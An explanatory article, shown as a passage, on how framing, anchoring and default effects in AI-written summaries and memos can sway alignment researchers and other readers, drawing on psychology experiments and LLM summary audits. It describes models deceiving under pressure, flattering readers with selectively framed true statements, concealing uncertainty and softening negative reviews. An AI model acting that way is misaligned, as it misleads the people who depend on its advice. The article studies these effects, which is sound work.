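# Framing and default effects in AI-written research advice

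## What are framing, defaults and anchoring in AI-written research advice?

A framing effect occurs when people judge the same information differently depending on how it is presented. Anchoring occurs when a number people saw earlier pulls their later estimate toward it. A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing, and people are more likely to end up with an option when it is the default. Psychologists knew of all three effects long before people used language models for advice. The effects raise a new question now that language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write some of the text researchers use to decide what to study and believe.

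The researchers discussed here work on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to tell whether they do. Much of this work is concrete. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for training methods that reduce each of ten language model failures without damaging the model's general ability. One of these failures is deception, which they define as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured".

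They gave the search for methods to AI agents, which produced two kinds of research advice. Four agents summarized the earlier literature on a failure such as deception in a survey. Other agents ranked candidate training methods and wrote a short paper on their top choice, which amounts to a recommendation. The remaining kind of advice is the risk estimate. In a hypothetical case, a team about to release a model might give its test results to an AI system and ask how likely the model is to deceive users.

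Most readers of the surveys and rankings were other agents. The short papers were also meant for people, because the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Wording matters most when a researcher has the text but no time to check the work behind it.

### How much research work AI already does

The large AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth of five steps above zero on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, and means that the AI completes most of a task from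 a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude had not reached the top step, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured.

In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents working on their own completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, the two categories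 closest to writing advice, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These are companies' measurements of themselves, so they should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported. Anthropic let in an outside evaluator, the non-profit METR, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

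None of these figures covers the summaries, recommendations or risk estimates that alignment researchers read. The closest to direct evidence is a set of interviews at OpenAI, which Infobae also described. Researchers who worked on the initial training of the newest model said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on safety monitoring, by contrast, credited every idea they named to a person. This is some evidence that AI advice has shaped safety work less, but it relies on researchers noticing where their ideas came from, and someone steered towards an idea by a well-written summary might sincerely think it was their own.

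### Framing

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs:

- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

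Of this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people die.
- Under program D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that 600 people die.

Only 22% chose C, even though A and C are the same program. If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble. Restating the outcomes cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians but give no figures for those groups.

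They explain this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A gamble that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* has the overall value *w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)*, where *v* is the felt value of an outcome and *w* is the weight a person gives to a probability.

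A square-root curve for *v*, chosen only for illustration, produces a reversal even with the probabilities left as they are. Saving 200 people for certain is worth √200, about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the certain option has the higher value. When the outcomes are counted as deaths, losing 400 people for certain is worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about −16.3, so the gamble has the higher value. The theory also holds that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences. The wording changed the reference point between the groups.

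The disease problem is an example of equivalence framing, which means stating one fact in two logically equivalent ways. Most differences between two pieces of research advice go beyond equivalent wording. Emphasis framing means changing what a text selects, stresses or puts first while keeping every statement true.

The opening summary of the paper by Chen and colleagues reports that 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods, and that their methods did worse than the best AI ones. The paper later explains that the humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, so the researchers decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. A two-line digest could keep the headline and drop these qualifications without saying anything false, but it would leave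 a reader with a rather different view of how far AI has overtaken alignment researchers.

### Anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which the anchor was a number between 0 and 100, obtained by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects. The experimenters asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the number 10 and 45 among people who saw 65, even though the numbers were plainly irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

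The proposed mechanism for anchoring is insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number in front of them, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. The starting point can also be a partial result of their own arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw it written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 and so on.

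A complex system such as a nuclear reactor malfunctions if any essential component fails. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people anchor on the small chance that each component fails and therefore underestimate the chance that at least one does. If a system depends on ten independent safeguards, each with a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. A report that lists only the ten individual chances is accurate but can lead readers to underestimate the combined risk.

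### Defaults, suggested options and choice architecture

A default is the option that takes effect if a person makes no decision. In countries with opt-out organ donation, for example, everyone counts as a donor until they remove themselves from the register. A suggested option is one that an adviser favours, but it takes effect only if the person adopts it. People often call both "defaults" when they talk about AI advice, but the difference matters because a person can keep a default by doing nothing and must at least agree to a suggestion. Whether the two influence people in the same way is an empirical question.

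Both belong to choice architecture, the arrangement in which options are presented, including their number, order, labels and default. Arrangement can change choices even when every option stays available and nobody recommends anything. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with a pair of bets. They asked 150 people to make two decisions:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

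The most common pair of choices, made by 73% of respondents, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better on both counts. When the experimenters showed another 86 people the two combined bets, all 86 chose the better one. An AI adviser that takes a researcher through a plan one decision at a time leaves the researcher to work out how the choices combine.

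### One test result, two memos

Suppose an alignment team has built a test for deceptive answers. The team tries it out by mixing 200 deceptive answers with ordinary ones, and the test catches 188 of them. A language model then writes a memo for the person who decides what to do next.

In memo A, the model writes that the test "detects 94%", calls the remaining risk low and recommends moving to the next stage. In memo B, it writes that the test "missed 12 deceptive answers" and lists moving to the next stage and improving the test first as two options, without recommending either. The model mentions the 200 planted cases in both memos.

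| Where the memos differ | Memo A | Memo B | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | "detects 94%" | "missed 12 deceptive answers" | Equivalence framing |
| The verdict on risk | "low" | none | Emphasis framing, if the evidence supports "low" |
| The prominent number | 94 | 12 | Anchor for later estimates |
| The recommendation | next stage | none | Suggested option |
| Options listed | one | two | Choice architecture |

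The top row depends on both memos stating the total of 200, which lets a reader of either memo work out the other's figure. Without the total, 12 missed answers could be 12 out of 20 or 12 out of 2,000, and memo B would simply be leaving out a fact.

"Low" is harder to classify because the test result alone cannot establish it. The risk also depends on how often the model deceives people in ordinary use and how much harm each deception does. If a model gives a million answers a day and one in a thousand is deceptive, a test that misses 6% of deceptive answers lets 60 through every day. Whether that is low depends on what the answers are about. If other evidence supports the word, it is emphasis. Otherwise, memo A contains an unsupported claim, which is a different problem from framing.

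Either number can become an anchor when the reader estimates something the test did not measure, such as the share of real, unplanted deception it would catch. She may start at 94% and adjust downwards. Unlike the number on the wheel, 94% is evidence about the quantity she is estimating, so some of its influence on her estimate is reasonable.

Neither memo contains a default. Memo A's recommendation would become one if the laboratory's procedure moved the model to the next stage on Friday unless somebody objected. The memo's wording could stay the same, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether a recommendation is a default.

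The disease problem can't be used to estimate the size of any effect here, because its respondents chose between a certain outcome and a gamble, while the memos describe the same success rate in terms of either successes or failures. No study found so far has measured how either kind of framing affects alignment researchers.

### False statements and flattery

If the model had written that the test caught 198 cases, anyone with the data could find the error. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked under this sort of check. A monitoring model compared each short paper with the code it described and rejected the paper if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Memos A and B would both pass a check against the data on the 188 catches and 12 misses. "Concealing uncertainty", in which a model answers confidently where it should signal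 what it does not know, is the closest to framing of the ten failures in that study.

Sycophancy, or flattery of the reader's own view, is also on that list. Chen and colleagues define it as caving to a user's stated belief "instead of holding the truth". Sycophancy depends on what the reader has told the model, whereas framing can influence readers even when a memo is written for nobody in particular. The two can occur together. If a model uses the same 200 cases to write memo A for a researcher who hopes to finish this week and memo B for a colleague who has voiced doubts, it has flattered both of them using only true statements about the test.

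## How can the effect of wording be separated from the effect of information?

If a researcher feels readier to release the model after reading memo A, that alone is not evidence of a framing effect. The memo gave her a test result she did not have before, and 188 catches out of 200 should reassure anyone who had expected 150. Even the disease problem isolates the effect of wording only if its two versions give readers the same information, which psychologists have debated for about thirty years.

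### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguished logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each entails the other, as "caught 94%" and "missed 6%" do. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. In their view, a framing effect is irrational only if the statements are information equivalent.

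The argument starts from the fact that listeners never receive a bare fact. They learn that somebody said something. "The test caught 94%" and "the test missed 6%" support the same conclusions, but a speaker's saying the one and a speaker's saying the other are different events, which may have different causes. Let C be a background condition that matters to the decision, such as this test catching more than most tests do. If speakers are likelier to say "caught" when C holds,

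P("caught" | C) > P("caught" | not C),

then Bayes' rule gives

P(C | "caught") > P(C | "missed").

A rational listener who hears "caught" should therefore think better of the test than one who hears "missed".

*Framing Effects and Rationality*, a later chapter by Sher and McKenzie, describes an experiment that tested whether speakers behave this way. People rolled a die six times and reported the outcome. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When each color came up three times, 83% of people reported the number of blacks if black was the rare color on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely, and suppose everyone who doesn't report the blacks reports the whites. Hearing "black three times out of six" should raise her probability that black was the rare color from 50% to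 about 70%, and hearing "white three times out of six" should lower it to about 21%.

Listeners infer information from a speaker's choice of words. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full and one empty glass, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the request.

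Word choice can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In an older experiment, people playing research managers gave a bigger budget to a team with 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one with 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie instead studied how speakers choose between these wordings. They described a team as either brilliant or hopeless, gave both teams the same record, and asked participants to report that record to a supervisor. Participants reported successes much more often for the brilliant team. A manager who gives more money to the team with "30 successes" is therefore responding to a real pattern in how people talk about good teams.

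None of this proves that the inference causes the framing effect. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes how Leong and colleagues tested that. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and the "made" readers valued him more highly. A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how a typical player does. The "made" readers tended to give lower estimates of how often typical players score. Each person in a third group saw one of these estimates, along with both figures for the player, 40% made and 60% missed. They valued him more when the estimate came from a "made" reader, so the inference alone reproduced the effect. The original effect was also much weaker among people who knew basketball well, who presumably had less need to guess what was typical.

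The same design would suit memos A and B. One group would read one of the memos and then estimate how many deceptive answers a typical test catches. A second group would see those estimates next to the full result of 188 catches and 12 misses. If the second group's judgments of the test differed as much as those of people who had read the memos, the wording would have worked by suggesting how many deceptive answers other tests catch.

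That suggested fact may still be false. A speaker's choice of words is evidence about the speaker's view, and it is evidence about the world only if that view is. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and in the other the order was reversed. Among participants who did not later cite one of these sentences as an influence, 77% judged boys naturally better at math when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among the majority who did cite one, the figures were 51% and 29%.

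Participants who scored higher on a separate test of reading implied meaning were more likely to favor whichever group the sentence treated as the standard. They read the sentence competently but drew a conclusion that the report's evidence did not support. An AI summary stating that AI reviewers do as well as human reviewers could have a similar effect, because it treats human review as the standard.

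### Does "200 will be saved" mean "at least 200"?

Another objection is that the sure option in the disease problem mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400. David Mandel argued in 2014 that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". On that reading, the two sure options are different programs, and it is sensible to prefer the one framed in lives saved.

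Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, examined Mandel's evidence and repeated his experiment. With the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% did when it was described as 400 people dying. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%. This gap was half as large, but with about 38 people in each group the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in his classes for years, and among 250 recent students, 63% took the sure option in one version and 25% in the other. Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed parts of it in a longer reply.

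McKenzie and colleagues also doubt the "at least" account, although they are sympathetic to the idea that framing effects can be rational. Similar effects occur with gambles for money, where few people would read a sure gain of a stated sum as that sum or more. They also report that the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger spelled out the sure option in full, stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. That result fits the "at least" account, but it also fits prospect theory, because the full description mentions both a gain and a loss and no longer pushes the reader towards either reference point.

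Information leakage explains differences between "caught 94%" and "missed 6%" rather well, but it doesn't fill the gap, because McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established it for choices between a sure thing and a gamble. Both options in the disease problem have the same frame, so an explanation would have to show why a speaker who describes both in terms of lives saved is thereby recommending the sure one. Unpublished work by Sher and McKenzie offers a hint of this. They gave people complete descriptions of both programs and let them choose how to present each to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described that program in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants gave the gamble a mixed description whichever program they preferred, so the result covers only half of the original problem.

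The "at least" reading deserves more attention in research advice than in the disease problem, because it is often right. If a team searches a model's ordinary answers and finds 12 deceptive ones, there are at least 12 and probably more. Memo B's 12 misses are an exact count only because the team planted all 200 cases itself.

### What can a reader infer from a language model's wording?

The argument from Bayes' rule requires only that wording vary with something the reader cares about, so it applies even if the speaker has no intentions. A language model learns from human writing, so it may have picked up the human habit of reporting successes for things that do well. If it wrote "caught" for 83% of good tests and 36% of poor ones, its readers could infer as much as the listeners in the dice example. If it wrote "caught" for 95% of both because its developer had trained it to sound encouraging,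 readers could infer nothing about the test from the word. A reader who was reassured by it would be making an inference that works with people but not with this model. If the model had chosen the word to please her, she could learn from it only what she had hoped to hear.

An auditor could measure these rates by giving a model the same 188 catches many times, varying the other information it gets about the test, and counting how often it writes "caught". Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a reader's response to a model's wording is reasonable.

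Experiments on framing have a similar problem. McKenzie and colleagues point out that randomly assigned wordings are uninformative, because chance determines which one a participant sees. Participants usually don't know this and may read the wording as they would in conversation. If so, a sensible habit misleads them in the experiment.

People can stop drawing inferences from wording when they have reason to. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) paired 146 students for a guessing game in which a messenger chose how to describe a quantity and a partner guessed the reference point behind the description. When both players scored for a correct guess, messengers chose informative wordings and guessers drew the right inferences. When the messenger scored only for a wrong guess, the wordings stopped being informative and guessers stopped drawing consistent inferences from them. The competitive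 rounds always came after the cooperative ones. The rules also told everyone whether the messenger was trying to help the guesser, which a researcher reading an AI memo is not told.

Some evidence suggests that people read text differently when they believe a language model wrote it. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an implausible word produced a smaller brain response when participants thought the sentence came from a language model than when they thought a person had written it. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) describes readers as interpreting a model's text in light of what they expect from it, including unreliable facts and correct grammar. According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, inferring an implied meaning depends on assuming that the partner chose one form over another for a reason.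 People who credit a language model with fewer reasons might therefore infer less from its wording. But these experiments recorded responses to odd words and irony, so they are weak evidence about how far a researcher would trust a deception test.

### Measuring what the wording costs

Instead of asking whether a reader should have responded to the wording, one can ask whether the response left her worse off. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, built a framework around that question. A person chooses between a safe option that always pays nothing and a risky one that pays a positive amount if it works and a negative amount if it fails. An AI system has information about which is likelier and puts it into words. The framework then compares average payoffs:

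- R₀ is what the person earns without advice, choosing as well as she can on what she already knows.
- R* is what she would earn by using the AI's information rationally, which means updating by Bayes' rule and taking the option with the higher expected payoff.
- R is what she actually earns after reading the advice as worded.

The information is worth at most R* − R₀, but the person actually gains R − R₀, so the loss is R* − R. Cheng and colleagues use the term "rhetorical misalignment" for cases where R falls below R*, meaning that the wording leads people to make worse decisions than they would if they used the same information rationally.

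Suppose a team must decide whether to adopt a safety method. Adoption is worth 1 if the method works and −4 if it fails, and rejection is worth 0. If the method works with probability *p*, adopting it has an expected value of *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Half of all methods work with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.7, and the AI system can tell which kind a method is but the team can't.

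| | Methods that work with probability 0.9 | Methods that work with probability 0.7 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.5 if adopted | −0.5 if adopted | R₀ = 0 |
| Rational use of the advice | adopt, 0.5 | reject, 0 | R* = 0.25 |
| Wording makes 0.7 look like 0.85 | adopt, 0.5 | adopt, −0.5 | R = 0 |

Without advice, the average probability is 0.8, which is the break-even point, so adopting every method and rejecting every method both yield an average gain of 0. Rational use of the advice yields 0.25 on average. If the system describes the weaker methods in a way that makes 0.7 look like 0.85, the team adopts those too and its average gain falls back to 0, so the wording has removed all the value of correct information.

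Small changes to the example make a large difference. Wording that makes 0.7 look like 0.78 changes the team's belief but does not lower its payoff, because 0.78 is still below 0.8. If two thirds of methods are the weaker kind, the team's best choice without advice is to reject everything, for a payoff of 0. The wording that inflates 0.7 to 0.85 then leaves it with a payoff of about −0.17, which is worse than having no advice.

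The framework also accounts for information leakage. The AI's wording depends on the information it has, which may include how a method compares with others. A reader who correctly guesses the comparison from the word "caught" moves closer to R*, so wording that changes her judgment can reduce the loss.

The framework requires a right answer, which research choices often lack. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's values are frequently too imprecise to rank every pair of options. For example, a researcher might consider a project's safety benefit somewhere between two and three times as important as its speed. She should then prefer a project scoring 5 on both to one scoring 4 on benefit and 6 on speed. If the second project's speed rises to 7.5, her values no longer determine which project she should prefer. An AI summary that leads her to choose one of them has influenced her, perhaps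 a great deal, but it hasn't made her choice worse by her own standards.

People differ about whether they want to resist the influence of wording. In unpublished experiments, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether a patient should let her doctor's choice between saying "80% cured" and "20% remain sick" affect her. Just over half thought that letting it affect her would be in her interest, and arguments on either side made no significant difference.

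### The study with medical readers

Cheng and colleagues ran a test with real people, using questions from the US medical licensing exam, which have right answers. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered about six questions. After each answer, they read an analysis by one of eight language models and could then revise their answer. The researchers collected 939 responses, and accuracy rose from 45.7% before the analysis to 57.5% after it.

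On average across the eight models, participants changed their answer in 27.58% of cases and went from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81%. The rate of these harmful changes ranged from zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 6.6% for a small model based on Llama 3.1. With GPT-5.1, participants made a harmful change in 2.4% of cases and corrected a mistake in 25.6%.

The 2.81% doesn't measure the effect of bad wording, because no participant saw the same information in two different wordings. The analyses differed in content as well as style, and they recommended an answer, which is itself information. The models' answers were wrong in 35% of cases. Among participants who had started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model was wrong and 5.6% when the model was right, so some of the harm probably came from wrong content. The 5.6% is a better place to look for effects of wording, but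 it would also include people who misread the analysis or had second thoughts, and no comparison group reconsidered their answers without reading an analysis.

The participants' explanations are of limited help. Cheng and colleagues coded 58.9% of the explanations they could classify as authority bias, meaning that the participant deferred to the AI as an expert source. Some deference was reasonable, since the models were right in 65% of cases and participants working alone were right in fewer than half. Participants also wrote their explanations after learning the correct answer, when it is easy to find something to blame for a mistake.

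One participant answered a question about cervical cancer correctly, then switched answers because the analysis mentioned a virus "leading to the disruption of normal cell cycle regulation". Cheng and colleagues read this as anchoring on a prominent phrase. They may be right, but the participant may instead have known of the mechanism only vaguely, learned about it from the analysis and applied it to the wrong answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second version of the text that describes the same mechanism in different words.

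### The simulation with fixed information

Cheng and colleagues tried to hold the information constant, but they used simulated readers. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote an analysis for each of 363 exam questions. Language models then split each analysis into single factual claims and rewrote the claims in neutral language. The eight models being tested all worked from this same set of claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 played two readers of the resulting text, one prompted to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and loss aversion. The share of correct answers stood in for the payoff, so the difference between the two readers' shares estimates R* − R.

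| Model that wrote the text | "Rational" reader correct | "Biased" reader correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% | 0.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% | −0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 85.9% | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.2% | 89.8% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT version | 76.8% | 71.0% | 5.8 |
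| Tülu 3 8B, DPO version | 74.9% | 72.1% | 2.8 |

For the five larger models, the difference is one or two questions out of 363, and its direction varies. The difference is clearly larger for the three small models, and Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that language alone can change decisions.

The "rational" column makes that hard to accept. The "rational" reader's accuracy falls from 93.6% to 74.9% across the models, when it should stay about the same if they all conveyed the same information. That drop is three times as large as the biggest difference between the two readers. Either the small models lost or garbled some of the claims, in which case the information was not constant, or the "rational" reader was itself swayed by wording. The neutral rewriting had already weakened at least one claim, changing "a perfect match for" a syndrome to "consistent with" it.

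The "biased" reader is also a problem because it showed bias almost regardless of what it read. In a check on 60 simplified problems, Cheng and colleagues counted how often each reader showed the bias that a slanted text was meant to produce. The "biased" reader showed it in 91% of cases when the text was neutral and in 92% to 94% when the text was slanted. Its prompt had told it to be biased, so much of the difference between the readers may come from their instructions. A cleaner test would give one reader both the model's text and the neutral version and compare the answers. The published results don't include scores for the neutral version in the main experiment.

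When the models wrote their own analyses without the common pool, the difference for GPT-5.1 grew from 0.4 to 3 points, and the two readers disagreed on 9.9% of questions instead of 1.1%. Here GPT-5.1 chose which facts to include as well as how to word them, which is closer to how researchers get advice. The larger difference suggests that a strong model's selection of facts may matter more than its phrasing. But the information varied again, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from framing.

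Simulated readers are language models rather than people, and models differ in how strongly wording affects them. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tests 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other, and some model families were far more sensitive to the wording than others. DeepSeek-V3.1 played every reader in the medical simulation, and a different model might have produced larger differences or none.

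## Do language models change the framing of what they summarise?

Researchers can study this question by comparing models' summaries with their sources or with human-written summaries, without using real or simulated readers. The audits so far suggest that models often change a text's tone and emphasis. But the rates depend heavily on what the researchers count as a change, and many of the models tested are old.

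### Changes in tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked six models to summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. A summary counted as changing the framing if its label differed from its source's, which happened in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models. This measures only overall tone, which is one part of emphasis framing.

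They also tested whether summaries favor the beginning of a text. They split each source into thirds and scored how similar the summary's content was to each third, with a maximum score of 1. They counted a summary as favoring early text if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Early text favored, reviews | Early text favored, interviews |
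|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only the first four models in the table and gave lower averages of 21.86% and 5.94%. Alessa and colleagues added Qwen and Gemma after a reviewer asked about them. Averaging the figures for all six models gives exactly the published 26.42% and 10.12%, so the whole increase comes from the two added models.

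Those two are newer than the others and mostly did worse, so there is no sign that the problem was fading. But none of the six was a leading model when the paper came out in December 2025, and Llama-3-8B's training data ended in March 2023. The rates are therefore weak evidence about the models that write research advice now.

Some of the changes may be labeling errors. To check GPT-4o-mini, Alessa and colleagues had it guess the star ratings of 500 reviews, and it put 92% of them in the right category. If it mislabels 8% of all texts, and its errors on reviews and their summaries are independent, both labels are right in 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, of cases. Roughly 15% of perfectly faithful summaries would then appear to change the framing. On reviews, three of the six models have rates of apparent framing change between 14.5% and 16%. The errors are probably correlated, because a review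 that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, and this would lower the 15%. Finding out by how much would require testing GPT-4o-mini on summaries that people had already checked.

A changed label doesn't always mean a bad summary. One customer praised a Samsung tablet's apps and looks, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept some of the praise, some of the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a framing change, although "negative" seems fair because the customer returned the tablet.

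Most of the changes in framing by the original four models were to or from neutral, and the most common one in reviews was from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative. This breakdown doesn't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models tend to lean positive.

Better evidence of a positive lean comes from a product that people use. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews, using an automatic sentiment score from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71.

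Part of that gap could arise without softening. If nine guests in ten write reviews that score 0.9 and the tenth writes one that scores −0.9, the reviews average 0.72, but a summary reporting that most guests were happy could score 0.9. The gap was widest, at about 0.45, for hotels with low ratings. That looks more like softening, since a faithful summary of a poor hotel should contain many complaints.

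The figures for early text are the least reliable in the study by Alessa and colleagues. Summaries of reviews were on average more similar to the first third of the review than to the middle, by 0.022 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.025 for Qwen3-4B. These gaps are almost the same, yet 7.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries exceeded the 0.05 cutoff, compared with 19.6% of Qwen3-4B's. A different cutoff could give quite different rates, and Alessa and colleagues describe theirs as a simple heuristic. They also assume that every part of an interview matters equally. The editor handling the paper at one conference objected that summarizing would then be pointless.

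### The purchase experiment

To test whether such changes matter, Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them and say whether they would buy the product. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said yes in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

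The paper's abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy, which confuses percentage points with relative change. The difference is about 32 percentage points, based on the rounded figures of 84% and 52%. In relative terms, people were 60% more likely to say they would buy.

The result also applies to a small minority of summaries. Alessa and colleagues used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says they picked extreme examples. About 4% of the review summaries from the original four models made this kind of change. If those summaries raised purchases by 31 points and the rest had no effect, the average effect across all summaries would be a little over one point.

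The statistics also call for some caution. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 78 for the difference in purchases. This kind of test cannot give a value above 70 on 70 answers, so each participant must have judged several products. The test treats those answers as independent, which overstates the evidence from 70 people.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of wording. According to ScienceBlog, one summary of headlamp reviews left out complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. A reader who then buys the headlamp may be responding sensibly to what she was told. The experiment does show that the selection of facts can change decisions a great deal.

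### Comparison with human summaries

One reviewer objected that Alessa and colleagues had not compared the models with people, who also choose what to stress when they summarize. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) makes that comparison for news. Its dataset, FIFO, contains 15,499 BBC article summaries written by 27 AI systems, and the baseline is the one-sentence summary that came with each article.

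A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words, assigning blame or stressing some facts over others. In one case, the human summary described a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. According to an AI summary, the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". The word "scandal" adds an interpretation, and the summary leaves out the kinds of meat that would explain the scandal.

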